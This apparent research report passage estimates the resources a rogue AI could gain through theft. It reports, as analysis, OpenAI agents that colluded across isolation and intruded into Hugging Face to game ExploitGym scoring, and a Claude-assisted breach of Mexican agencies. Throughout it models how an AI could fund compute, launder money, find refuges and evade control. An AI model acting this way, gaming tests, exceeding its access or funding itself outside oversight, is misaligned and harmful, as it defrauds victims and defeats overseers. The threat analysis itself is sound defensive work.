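LuBian was a mining pool, a group of computers that mine bitcoin together and share the rewards. It had facilities in China and Iran, and in May 2020 it controlled almost 6 percent of the computing power on the Bitcoin network. In August 2025 the analysis company Arkham (2025) announced that somebody appeared to have stolen 127,426 bitcoins from LuBian on 28 and 29 December 2020. The bitcoins were worth $3.5 billion in December 2020 and $14.5 billion at the time of the announcement. LuBian lost more than 90 percent of its bitcoins.

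Arkham believes the thief guessed the keys. A Bitcoin key is a very large number that a computer is supposed to choose at random. A typical wallet has at least 128 bits of randomness, which gives about 340 trillion trillion trillion possibilities. LuBian's keys allegedly had only 32 bits, which gives 4.3 billion, and Tom's Hardware points out that a gaming computer could try that many. A thief generates each possible key, works out its address, and checks whether that address holds any coins. A program that tried a million keys a second would try them all in 72 minutes.

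Weak key generation in wallet software is well documented. *CVE-2023-39910* (2023), an entry by the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE on the Milk Sad flaw, describes wallet software that limited its keys to 32 bits of randomness whatever settings the user chose. Thieves exploited the flaw in June and July 2023. The researchers who named it generated the possible keys and found 2,630 wallets with a similar weakness. Milk Sad's *Update #13* (2025) reports more than 224,000 others in the same group. Some had held very large sums, and the researchers connected those wallets to LuBian.

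What happened to the money is less certain. VnExpress' *Bí ẩn 127.000 Bitcoin giữa ông trùm Chen Zhi và chính phủ* reports that LuBian belonged to the Prince Group, a company run by Chen Zhi. In October 2025, American prosecutors charged Chen with running online scams, an accusation his lawyers dispute. The prosecutors also announced that the government held 127,271 bitcoins connected with him, almost exactly the number that disappeared from LuBian.

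The prosecutors have not explained how the government got the coins. A Chinese state agency accuses the United States of stealing them, while others suspect that a sympathetic hacker took them and handed them over. Nobody has published proof that whoever moved the coins in 2020 guessed the keys, although the weak keys make this the most likely explanation.

LuBian's wallets were weakly defended and held billions of dollars, regardless of who took the money. They are a real counterpart to the data centre with no password in the earlier worked example.

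### Why nobody noticed

Herley's thieves couldn't see how much money was in a stranger's bank account, whereas anyone can see the balance of every Bitcoin address. But an address with a weak key looks exactly like one with a strong key. To find out whether a key is weak, a thief has to guess which faulty program created it and how that program used its random numbers. The thief can do this on a private computer without touching the wallet, so the owner gets no warning before the coins leave.

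Finding the faulty program takes more skill than trying the keys. The wallet security company Safeheron reports that the Milk Sad researchers needed a tip from an anonymous colleague before they could link separate groups of weak wallets. The software had not always started at the same point in its sequence of random numbers. About two years passed between the discovery of the first weak wallets and the announcement of the theft. Robbing LuBian's wallets was therefore harder than a 32-bit search, though probably much easier than robbing a well-run exchange.

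LuBian's owners also had reasons to keep quiet, and the transfers didn't look like a theft. ChainCatcher's *The private key of 15 billion dollars in Bitcoin was accidentally cracked* explains that Bitcoin's price was rising fast at the time, so researchers thought the managers might have sold their coins or moved them to new wallets. LuBian stopped mining early in 2021, and DL News reports that observers blamed pressure from regulators in China and Iran. In an earlier post hosted by Distrust, the Milk Sad researchers wondered how so much money had ended up in so few weak wallets, but said only that a theft in December 2020 was possible.

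A similar mistake came to light in July 2026. The Hacker News' *Coldcard Hardware Wallet Flaw Linked to $70 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026) reports that somebody emptied 1,196 Bitcoin addresses in 41 minutes. Analysts traced the theft to Coldcard, a small device meant to keep keys away from the internet. An error in March 2021 had made it create keys with too little randomness, only about 40 bits on one model, according to the manufacturer. Trying that many keys would take 256 times as long as for LuBian, or about 13 days at a million a second. Jacobs's *A Coldcard firmware flaw let hackers drain $70 million in Bitcoin* (2026) reports that the losses soon reached $88.6 million. The owners had taken unusual care over security.

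In both cases, nobody exploited the weakness while it was unknown, and then one attacker took most of the money almost at once. Known flaws of this kind are worth little to a latecomer, because other thieves will already have checked every affected wallet. Any large sums still exposed must depend on flaws that nobody has found or that only a few people know about. An AI that reads wallet software carefully could find more of these flaws, but no one can estimate how much money they would expose.

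### What stolen money would buy

The rental price of a chip gives a rough conversion from money into computing power:

GPU-years = money ÷ (hourly rental price × 8,760)

A GPU-year is the use of one chip for a year, or 8,760 hours. Suppose an H100 rents for $3 an hour, a round figure for illustration, since big cloud companies often charge more and small ones less. A GPU-year then costs $26,280. If the price doubles, all the results below halve.

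| Source of the money | Amount | H100-years at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| New flaws in 2,849 live contracts | $3,694, before costs | 0.14 |
| Contracts exploited after 1 March 2025, in SCONE-bench | $4.6 million | 175 |
| Coldcard, the first 41 minutes | $70.2 million | 2,670 |
| Binance, the part not frozen | About $3 billion | 114,000 |
| LuBian, at its value in 2020 | $3.5 billion | 133,000 |

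The three eight-chip servers that can run Kimi K3 would cost $72 an hour, or about $631,000 a year. Money stolen through the flaws in the live contracts would pay for two days, while the $4.6 million in SCONE-bench would pay for seven years. A few contracts holding moderate sums would therefore be enough for an AI that only had to keep itself running.

The 5,000 H100-equivalents in the worked example would cost $131 million a year. Neither Coldcard nor the contracts in SCONE-bench's newer group would cover that, but LuBian would have covered it for more than 26 years. An AI that needed this much compute would have to find a rare target that was both rich and weakly defended, or rob a large exchange.

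A rogue AI that had to match a leading laboratory could not fund itself through theft. Renting as much computing power as Colossus 2 at the same price would cost about $39 billion a year. According to The National, theft and fraud have taken about $30 billion in cryptocurrency since 2011, including Binance. There might also not be enough chips available to rent.

### Tracing, freezing and laundering

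The table assumes that a thief can spend everything. If the thief can spend only a fraction k of the money, the number of GPU-years must be multiplied by k, and the Binance theft shows how quickly k can fall. Geo News' *Crypto platform Binance confirms major hack, more than $2.5bn frozen* (2026) reports that Tether froze about $1.6 billion and Circle more than $800 million. Both companies issue stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies pegged to the dollar, and can block any address from spending them. Binance later put the frozen amount at about $3 billion, nearly half of what it had lost.

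No company can freeze bitcoin or ether the way an issuer can freeze its stablecoin, so a thief who acts fast will exchange stablecoins for one of these. Investigators can still follow the coins from one address to the next, because every transfer is public. They usually catch up with thieves who try to convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money, since most exchanges must verify their customers' identities and can hold suspicious deposits.

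Marino and Juels list several ways around these controls. A thief can use exchanges that barely check identities or that operate in countries with no rules. A thief can also use a mixer, which pools many people's coins and pays them out again so that outsiders can't easily tell whose are whose. The address that received the Binance money got its first funds from a mixer called Tornado Cash.

Recovery also depends on the type of theft. Blockaid found that project teams could sometimes freeze the money or negotiate its return after attacks on code, but after key thefts the money usually passed through mixers or from one blockchain to another. Stolen money is therefore easier to recover after attacks on code, the kind that current AI agents have practised most.

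A rogue AI may not need ordinary money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao et al., 2026) points out that some services already accept cryptocurrency for language model use and that cloud companies are starting to accept it for servers. An AI could therefore pay for computing power directly and avoid exchanges that check customers' identities. The paper also notes that there is little evidence so far of agents earning enough to cover their own costs for long. But an AI that had stolen $4.6 million could run Kimi K3 for years without earning anything.

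Companies that rent out chips could still refuse to serve the AI. The US Department of Commerce proposed in January 2024 requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, but some companies still check very little. A customer who spends $72 an hour looks like a small start-up, but one who wants 5,000 H100s will spend $15,000 an hour and will probably have to negotiate a contract with people who ask what the chips are for. The AI could split the order among hundreds of accounts, but each account would be another chance for somebody to notice, and the AI would lose the fast connections between chips that training a large model requires.

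An AI running on rented chips also has to start spending stolen coins soon after the theft, because it must pay rent every day. A human thief can leave the coins untouched for years until investigators lose interest. The AI could wait if it ran on hacked machines in the meantime, or it could steal small amounts that nobody tries hard to trace.

Losses in laundering matter much less if the AI needs little money. To run Kimi K3 for a year, it would have to keep only 14 percent of a $4.6 million haul. To rent 5,000 H100s for a year, it would have to keep just over 2 percent of the $6.3 billion from Binance, but it would still have to launder and spend that $131 million while investigators around the world looked for it.

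## Weakly governed jurisdictions

A rogue AI with stolen money or hijacked servers might last longer in a country whose police and regulators can't or won't act. A weak state could offer it resources to take, such as badly protected reserves, databases or computers, and shelter for money and machines from elsewhere. Poverty limits how much there is to take in a country, but has little bearing on how much the country can shelter.

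### How AI chips are spread across countries

The United States has received 72 percent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022, and China about 10 percent, including the chips it makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That leaves roughly 18 percent for all other countries combined. The American share is growing. It was 60 to 63 percent in each year from 2022 to 2024 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI figures in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*.

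Poor countries have very little computing capacity. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* estimates that low-income countries have less than 0.1 percent of the world's co-location capacity, which is data-centre space that companies rent for their own servers. Middle-income countries other than China and India have 48 percent of the world's people but only 1 percent of the capacity of the 500 most powerful supercomputers. According to a count described in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, nine large cloud companies had AI chips in only 33 countries, 24 of which had the equipment to train models.

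Even a small share of the world's AI chips could be enough for an AI that only had to survive. If low-income countries had 0.1 percent of them, they would have about 20,000 H100-equivalents, although the real figure is probably far lower because AI chips are more concentrated than data centres in general.

Data centres in weakly governed states may also belong to companies that can protect them. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* examines 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and finds that American companies operate 48 percent of them by investment value. An intruder who attacks one of these sites faces the company's security staff, even where the local police are weak. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a machine's location doesn't determine who uses it, since many owners rent out their machines over the internet. A rogue AI with money can therefore use chips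 in a well-governed place such as Virginia from anywhere.

### What the national rankings measure

The best-known comparison of national cyber defences is the *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024) from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. It scores 194 countries on their laws, technical measures, organisation, training and cooperation, and sorts them into five tiers, with Tier 1 the highest. This is the latest edition, since ITU only began inviting countries to take part in the next one in April 2026.

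The index appears to support the claim that more valuable targets are harder to attack. The United States is in Tier 1 and China in Tier 2, so at least 82 percent of recent AI computing power went to countries in the top two tiers. Poorer countries are also less likely to have a national team that responds to computer break-ins. Such teams exist in 89 percent of high-income countries but only 46 percent of low-income ones.

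But the tiers don't follow wealth closely. Bangladesh, Pakistan, Rwanda and Tanzania are in Tier 1, above Canada and Switzerland in Tier 2 and New Zealand in Tier 3. Liechtenstein, one of the richest countries in the world, is in Tier 4 with Cambodia and Haiti.

This is possible because the index records whether a country has taken certain measures, regardless of how well they work, so a law counts even if nobody enforces it. ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024 Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) gives "more cybersecure" as an example of how not to describe a high-scoring country. About 90 percent of the experts who helped set the weights worked for governments. The tiers are therefore weak evidence of how hard a country's systems are to attack, and they can't show how well a particular bank or data centre protects itself.

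### Large prizes in weaker countries

Some countries with low scores or modest incomes have a lot to steal. The IFC, the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, counts almost 3,000 data centres in emerging markets. India, a lower-middle-income country, launched a national AI programme in 2024 with roughly 34,000 graphics processors, according to ORF Middle East. The Federal Reserve (2026) expects notable expansions in Asia and the Middle East, but expects the United States to keep its lead.

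Other examples are easier to judge one at a time.

| Country | ITU tier | What is there | What stands in a thief's way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armenia | 4 | A planned data centre with thousands of Nvidia's Blackwell chips | An American start-up, Firebird, is behind the project |
| El Salvador | 4 | More than 7,000 bitcoins in late 2025 | The government spreads them over many addresses |
| Iraq | 4 | Foreign reserves of around $100 billion | Much of the money is in New York |
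| Mexico | 2 | Tax and identity records for most of the population | Records are hard to turn into money |

El Salvador comes closest to a rich target that depends entirely on a weak state. At the August 2025 price used for LuBian, its 7,000 bitcoins would be worth about $800 million, enough to rent 5,000 H100s for six years at $3 an hour each. No foreign bank has to approve a bitcoin payment, so the coins' safety depends on how well the keys are protected. However, a low national score is not evidence that the people guarding the keys are careless.

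Iraq's reserves are more typical of what poor and middle-income governments own. A central bank keeps much of its foreign money in accounts and bonds abroad, because it needs dollars and euros to pay for imports. A thief who controls the central bank's computers can order payments, but they go through only if banks in richer countries carry them out.

### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016, hackers ordered payments of $951 million from the account that Bangladesh's central bank kept at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They got away with $81 million.

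The central bank was unusually poorly defended for an institution with reserves of about $28 billion. Mohammad Shah Alam, who led the police's forensic investigation, told Reuters that the bank had no firewall and linked its computers with second-hand $10 switches. Better switches could have separated the room that handled international payments from the rest of the network. The bank sent its payment orders through SWIFT, the messaging system banks use worldwide, and a valid message carried the bank's full authority.

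The hackers were much more capable than they needed to be to get past these defences. American prosecutors, who attributed the theft to North Korea, traced it to emails that the hackers sent to the bank's staff about a year earlier. Accomplices opened accounts in Manila in May 2015 and left them untouched for months. The hackers wrote software that hid the payments from the bank's records and stopped a printer from producing the usual confirmations. They sent the orders on a Thursday evening, just before the weekend in Bangladesh. By the time the bank's staff understood what had happened, it was the weekend in New York, and the following Monday was a holiday in the Philippines.

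The New York Fed paid five of the 35 orders, for a total of $101 million, and held back the other 30, partly by luck. The Manila accounts were at a branch on Jupiter Street, and Jupiter was also the name of a shipping company under American sanctions against Iran. The match led the Fed's staff to look more closely, and they noticed that the payments were strange. One of the five paid orders was $20 million for a charity in Sri Lanka. The hackers had misspelled "foundation" in the charity's name, a bank handling the transfer asked about it, and the money was returned.

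The remaining $81 million reached Manila. The branch released most of it after Bangladesh Bank had asked it to stop the payments, and launderers moved the money through casinos, which Philippine money-laundering law did not yet cover. A casino agent later returned about $15 million.

The thieves therefore kept about 7 percent of the $951 million they tried to steal. At $3 per H100-hour, the full amount would pay for about 36,000 H100-years. The $66 million still missing would pay for about 2,500, enough to rent 5,000 H100s for six months. Even this smaller sum, stolen from a poor country, is far more than an AI would need to run Kimi K3.

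The case gives less reason to think that an AI with little skill could do the same. Breaking into the bank's network may have been easy, but the thieves also had to understand SWIFT's software, have accounts in another country and find people willing to go to a bank and a casino in person. Cashing out was the hard part, and most of the protection was in New York. SWIFT has since made basic security measures compulsory for every bank that uses it, which should help the weakest banks most.

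It also shows that a country's rank is a poor guide to its individual institutions. Bangladesh's Tier 1 rank could reflect real improvements after 2016, but the index would not detect a missing firewall at a central bank.

### The breach of Mexican agencies

The hackers in Bangladesh were professionals who prepared for a year. A decade later, someone with much less skill used commercial AI models to break into the Mexican government.

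The security company Gambit Security uncovered the campaign. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that the intruder told Claude, in Spanish, to act as an elite hacker. The model looked for flaws in government networks, wrote programs to exploit them and worked out how to automate data theft. The first reports described about a month of activity, but Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* dates the campaign from December 2025 to mid-February 2026. It attributes the campaign to a small group that used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine federal and state agencies.

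The intruders took about 195 million identity and tax records, by Gambit's count. Mexico has about 130 million people, so some records must be duplicates or belong to companies or dead people. SOCRadar, a security company, reports that the intruders also took health, electoral and procurement data.

Turning this into money would take more work. One of the intruders' tools looked up taxpayers in the systems of the tax authority, SAT, and another used the results to produce false tax certificates. Thomson Reuters quotes the request for the lookup tool, "Make a Python or something like that…", as a sign that the person who wrote it knew little about programming. The certificates contained real data but no valid digital seal, so they would fool only people who didn't check the seal. A criminal could use them to pose as a legitimate business and obtain credit or goods, but would have to deceive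 a new victim each time.

Selling the records in bulk would be simpler but would probably earn little. If all 195 million sold for a tenth of a cent each, the thief would get $195,000, which would pay for less than four months of running Kimi K3. Buyers can also copy and resell the records, so the price would soon fall. Nobody has publicly shown that the intruders made any money.

They did reach one sizeable piece of hardware, a cluster of 13 servers belonging to the state of Jalisco. Governments mostly use such clusters for databases and office software, and there is no sign that this one had AI chips, so it probably couldn't have run a large model.

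This breach is good evidence that AI lowers the skill needed to attack a government, but it does little to show that such an attack supplies the resources a rogue AI needs. The records would be more useful to an AI trying to blackmail officials or impersonate people.

### Shelter for money taken elsewhere

North Korea is in ITU's lowest tier and has almost no AI chips that a rogue AI could steal. It is also home to the group that TRM Labs blames for the $6.3 billion Binance theft. Its hackers steal from rich targets abroad, and their government protects them from arrest.

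Private criminals have found similar protection in Southeast Asia. In Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, gangs run guarded compounds where workers, many of them held captive, trick people in other countries into sending money through fake romances and fake investments. The United Nations human rights office estimated in 2023 that the gangs were holding about 120,000 people in Myanmar and 100,000 in Cambodia. The compounds survive because local officials or armed groups take a share of the profits.

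The United States Institute of Peace estimated in 2024 that gangs in the three countries steal about $43.8 billion a year, around 40 percent of the countries' combined official economic output. If that is even roughly right, the size of a national economy sets no useful limit on how much stolen wealth can pass through it. That is more than the $39 billion a year it would cost to rent as much computing power as Colossus 2, but it is the whole industry's income before expenses, and no single gang has anything close to it.

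The gangs still need the rest of the world's financial system. The Huione Group, a Cambodian company, moved money for many of them. The US Treasury found that Huione had laundered at least $4 billion between 2021 and early 2025, and in October 2025 the Treasury barred American banks from dealing with the company. Tether had already frozen almost $30 million in one of Huione's wallets. A gang can keep bitcoin in Cambodia without anyone's permission, but to buy something valuable with it, the gang usually needs an exchange, bank or supplier that will accept it.

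Protection can also end suddenly. Chen Zhi, whose company reportedly owned LuBian, had been an adviser to Cambodian prime ministers. Cambodia arrested him in January 2026, three months after American prosecutors charged him, and sent him to China. A rogue AI that paid a local official for shelter would be in a worse position than Chen, because it could not go to court and the official could keep the servers.

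### Hosting firms that ignore complaints

A rogue AI would need a safe place for its machines as well as its money. Bulletproof hosting firms rent servers to criminals and ignore complaints from victims and the police. Many have owners in Russia, where Western police can't arrest them, but their servers may be in other countries.

Zservers, a firm in the Siberian city of Barnaul, rented servers to the ransomware gang LockBit. The United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on it in February 2025, and Dutch police then seized 127 of its servers in Amsterdam. After similar sanctions on Aeza, a firm in St Petersburg, its managers moved some of its internet addresses to a company registered in Britain. Britain and the Netherlands are both in ITU's Tier 1. Permissive hosting therefore depends more on companies that hide who their customers are, and on slow cooperation between governments,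 than on whether a country is poor.

This arrangement suits human criminals better than it would suit a rogue AI. The owners of Zservers could lose every machine in Amsterdam and still be free in Barnaul to start again. An AI exists only where a copy of it is stored or running, so a raid on the machines threatens the AI itself. It could keep backups in several countries, but it would have the strongest reason to place the machines, rather than the company that owns them, beyond the reach of the police.

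### Getting chips and electricity to a refuge

To do that, it would have to bring AI chips into a country that has few. Smugglers have shown that this is possible on a large scale. American export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total computing power.

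One route seems to go through Malaysia. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion of servers to China. Malaysia is in Tier 1 of the ITU index, but the index doesn't cover customs checks. Epoch AI collected evidence on individual dealers, including a student with six A100s and a trader with 4,800 H100-equivalents, almost as many as in the worked example.

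These smugglers served paying companies in a large industrial country. A refuge in a poor country would be harder to supply, and the chips would need electricity once they arrived. In February 2025, Thailand cut off power, fuel and internet to several scam centres across the border in Myanmar. The gangs switched to generators and to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. That October, SpaceX disabled more than 2,500 Starlink terminals near the scam centres.

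An AI could keep running through such cuts if it needed only a few servers. An eight-H100 server uses about 10 kilowatts at full load, so the three servers for Kimi K3 need about 30. A diesel generator could power them on roughly 200 litres of fuel a day, not counting cooling. By the same calculation, 5,000 H100s would need more than 6 megawatts and about 40,000 litres a day, or at least one large tanker truckload. Few armed groups could arrange that for long, and people selling the fuel or studying satellite images would notice.

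National poverty therefore limits a rogue AI that tries to run thousands of chips in a country where nobody will disturb it, because it has to import the chips, power them and keep its protectors loyal. If the AI needs only a few servers and can pay for them with money from richer countries, the country's poverty matters little, and how long its officials would take to act matters much more.

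## Weak entry points that lead to valuable systems

An intruder can gain far more from a target than the target itself holds. In the Bybit theft of 2025, thieves reached about $1.5 billion through a software developer's laptop, a kind of target that would rank near the bottom by wealth.

Owners tend to protect a machine according to what they would lose with it. A laptop is cheap to replace, so its owner may neglect it even while it is logged in to the company's cloud account. Sometimes the loss falls on somebody else, as when a supplier's mistake lets thieves rob its customers. There is therefore less economic reason to expect good protection on a machine that gives access to something valuable than on one that holds something valuable itself.

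### Counting what a target opens

A simple rule includes both kinds of value:

total value = what the target holds + (chance of getting into system A × total value of A) + (chance of getting into system B × total value of B) + …

The total value of A includes the value of any systems A gives access to, so the calculation starts with the last system in the chain and works backwards. In this example, which uses made-up figures, an office laptop may lead to an administrator's computer, which may lead to a cloud account.

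| System | Holds | Leads to | Chance of getting through | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud account | $500,000 | Nothing further | | $500,000 |
| Administrator's computer | $1,000 | Cloud account | 10% | $51,000 |
| Office laptop | $20 | Administrator's computer | 20% | $10,220 |

The administrator's computer is worth $1,000 + 0.1 × $500,000, or $51,000. The laptop is worth $20 + 0.2 × $51,000, or $10,220. A home gaming computer that gives access to no other system is worth only the $200 it holds. That is ten times what the laptop holds, but about one-fiftieth of the laptop's total value.

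These are averages. Only 2 percent of break-ins on such laptops would reach a cloud account, so an AI that broke into one laptop would probably get almost nothing. If it broke into 100 of them at different companies, it would have an 87 percent chance of reaching at least one account.

Adding up total values can also count the same money many times. If 500 laptops in one company lead to the same account, their total values come to $5.1 million, ten times what the account holds. A better way to include access in R(c), the resources within a model's reach, is to count each system once and adjust its hardness. An intruder needs enough skill for the hardest step on a route, so a system's adjusted hardness is that of the hardest step on the easiest route to it.

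Suppose that one of the data centres in the earlier worked example has a hardness of 5 for an attacker on the internet. An attacker who has taken over an administrator's home computer, which has a hardness of 1, faces only one more step, with a hardness of 2, so the data centre's hardness falls to 2. A model with a skill of 2 then gains another 10,000 H100-equivalents, and the resource-based threshold falls from 3 to 2.

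If the remaining step also had a hardness of 5, the badly protected home computer would make no difference. In real cases, the difficulty of the rest of the route therefore matters more than how easily the intruder got in.

### A key on a researcher's server

METR, the organisation that grew out of ARC Evals, lost control of a valuable API key through a researcher's personal server. An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use a company's AI models and bills the use to an account. METR (2026) reports that in March 2026 the researcher was running AI agents on the server, which was rented from Amazon. The researcher had deliberately made it reachable from the internet, behind a Google login. But the software, much of it written by an AI, contained a mistake that silently switched the login off.

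For several days, anyone who found the server could use it. An outsider found it and asked one of the agents for its key. METR suspects that the outsider had searched newly registered websites for words connected with language models or agents. Such a word suggests that there is a key to steal, because people who run agents usually need one to pay for them. Herley's thieves had no comparable sign of which targets were valuable.

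Over the next three weeks, the outsider used model credits worth about $600,000. METR didn't lose any cash, because the models' developer had given it the credits for free.

METR gives several reasons why nobody noticed. Its tests use enormous numbers of tokens, so heavy use looked normal, and its staff were used to strange error messages, including rate-limit warnings. The internal usage display did not show every user the requests that the developer had blocked for exceeding the rate limit. METR was not paying, so no bill arrived and no budget ran out. At the time, keys of this kind could not have a spending limit.

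The stolen key worked only for public models. METR keeps the keys to unreleased models, and to models without their usual safeguards, behind separate barriers, and this researcher had no access to those keys. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), published a month before the theft, describes some of these barriers, including a private network with its own login and a further check on every request to a model. METR found no sign that the intruder had obtained anything beyond the one key.

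At the rental price used earlier, $600,000 would keep Kimi K3 running for almost a year. But credits are less useful to a rogue AI than cash because they pay only for the developer's own models. An AI could not use them to run a copy of itself unless it was one of the models the developer offers.

An API key can also give access to far more than its owner could pay for. *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* (Maruccia) describes a team of three developers in Mexico who normally spent $180 a month on Google's AI services. Somebody apparently stole their key and ran up about $82,000 in charges in two days. How much the thief could take depended on when Google would cut off the key, and hardly at all on how much money the developers had.

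### A supplier's laptop and $1.5 billion

The Bybit theft of February 2025 began at one of its suppliers, Safe Wallet. Bybit kept a large amount of ether in a cold wallet, meaning one whose keys stay off the internet. Several employees had to approve each payment from it on a web page run by Safe Wallet.

The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) reports that intruders got into a Safe Wallet developer's laptop on 4 February, when the developer downloaded a program, probably after being tricked by the intruders. The developer was one of very few people at the company with wide access. The intruders stole the laptop's session tokens, the temporary credentials that keep a person logged in, and used them to enter Safe Wallet's Amazon cloud account without passing its second login check.

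The intruders spent 5 to 17 February in the account and kept to the developer's working hours to avoid notice, according to Cyber Security News' *Bybit Hack*. On 19 February they altered the code of the web page. NCC Group's *In-depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack* explains that the page worked normally except when Bybit was about to make a payment from its cold wallet. Bybit's staff saw what looked like a routine transfer, and by approving it they gave the intruders control of the wallet.

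Bybit's own computers seem to have been secure. DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds* reported that Sygnia, a security company that investigated the theft, had so far found no break-in there. An assessment of Bybit alone could have rated the exchange's security highly and missed the compromised laptop, because it belonged to a different company.

Only the first step of the route was weakly defended, however, and the rest took professionals. Investigators attribute the theft to North Korean hackers, who had to stay unnoticed in the cloud account for almost two weeks and write code that would deceive one customer without alerting the others. A beginner who got into the same laptop would probably have found nothing to steal.

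A thief can use a route through a supplier only once or twice, because the first large theft leads the supplier to close it. The formula therefore overstates a supplier's value unless the thief can rob many customers at the same time. In the Safe Wallet case, it would count every customer's wallet in the laptop's reachable value.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

The largest known break-in by AI agents did not involve money. It happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, where an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records of about 1,300 agents for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages, and that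 about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Within hours, the agents found a way to work out the correct flags without using the flaws. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scoring program would also check how they got each flag. They hoped Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scoring worked, so that they could trick it.

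Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. An agent could have several motives.

| What the agent wanted | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| To explore and see what turned up | 44 |
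| To help other agents | 21 |

The researchers did not have time to check these classifications closely, but Hugging Face reached a similar conclusion from its own evidence. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's view that the agent carried out the whole intrusion in an attempt to cheat on the test.

The value of a target depends on what the attacker is trying to do, and an attacker can be wrong about what would help. Bitcoin would have been useless to these agents because money could not raise their scores, but a file about the scoring program seemed worth days of work. The file would have been useless too. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

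The agents began with weakly defended targets. According to OpenAI, one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. The agents had also taken over an application that a customer of Modal, which rents out computing power, had left without a login. They found nothing there that helped with the test, but used the application as a base for attacking Hugging Face.

The users' credentials did not give access to Hugging Face's own servers, so the agents had to find and exploit previously unknown flaws to reach them. They had administrator-level access to several groups of machines less than 13 hours after running their first command on one of the servers. The attack therefore began with a mistake that anyone could have exploited and continued with steps that needed one of the most capable models of the time.

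The agents also collected credentials for cloud accounts, databases and code, which might have been valuable to an AI that wanted computing power or money. Wijk and colleagues did not assess how far the intrusion reached, so their findings don't show what such an AI could have taken. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) concludes that the agents were pursuing their task and no broader goal. It also warns that a similar intrusion could easily have done more damage at an organisation with weaker defences than Hugging Face, which used its own AI to detect the attack.

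### Separation, spending limits and short-lived keys

Defenders can stop weakly defended systems from leading to valuable ones without securing every laptop. If they separate their systems, an intruder who gets into one has little chance of getting into the next. Spending limits reduce what a stolen access key is worth, and short-lived keys give a thief less time to use them. If every organisation did all this well, weakly defended targets would be worth roughly what they hold, and the argument that they can't supply a dangerous AI would stand.

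Separation kept the intruder from reaching METR's sensitive keys in March, but it was less complete than METR believed. In May, METR accidentally exposed a database that was supposed to hold only results from public models but also contained some sensitive data. Attackers probing METR's systems at the time tried the exposed service but apparently missed the flaw that would have let them in. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw.

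A spending limit would have reduced the loss in March, but METR would have had trouble choosing one. The thief used about $29,000 of credits a day. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 in six days to investigate the Hugging Face attack, more than twice the thief's daily rate. A limit high enough for METR's busiest legitimate work might not have stopped the thief. A limit would have been much more useful to the developers in Mexico, who could have set one at $500 a month without affecting their normal use.

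Short-lived keys would not necessarily have helped METR either. The intruder had created a way back into the researcher's server and could have collected each new key until somebody shut the server down. Session tokens usually expire within hours or days, but the intruders at Safe Wallet kept their access for almost two weeks, presumably by taking fresh tokens from the developer's laptop. A short-lived key limits the damage only if the thief can no longer reach the place where the owner gets new ones.

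Bybit's defences failed for another reason. Several people had to approve the payment, but they were all reading the same false web page. Three approvers who each independently miss a fraudulent payment 1 time in 10 will all miss it 1 time in 1,000, but if they rely on the same page, a convincing forgery deceives all three. A limit on payment size might not have helped, since the staff had unknowingly approved a change in who controlled the wallet. Keeping the ether in several wallets, with different software for each, would have reduced the loss.

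Some of Hugging Face's defences worked. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and the company checked its published software and found it clean. Many other organisations download that software, so an intruder who altered it might have reached their computers as well. One agent obtained temporary credentials for a single machine, and Hugging Face's systems refused its requests for wider access, but other agents got further by different routes. The remaining agents lost their access when Hugging Face revoked the stolen keys on 13 July. Spending limits were irrelevant because the agents were copying information, not running up a bill.

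The number of agents also made separation less likely to work. If a barrier stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts and the attempts are independent, there is about an even chance that at least one of 700 attempts succeeds. The agents' attempts were not independent, because most of the agents were copies of one model and likely to have similar ideas. But the agents shared what they found, so one success could help hundreds of them.

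OpenAI's technical report on the incident concludes that separation and strict access limits are as important as ever, but recommends several independent controls for each purpose so that defenders never rely completely on one. It also warns that agents can combine flaws, credentials and permissions into routes that defenders miss when they assess each weakness separately.

### Ranking targets by wealth

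A ranking by wealth would include Bybit but leave out the laptop through which thieves robbed it. It would also place METR's researcher and the three Mexican developers far below a household with some savings. These errors are hard to correct because nobody has a complete list of which machines give access to which systems. METR took three weeks to learn that somebody had reached its credits through the researcher's server.

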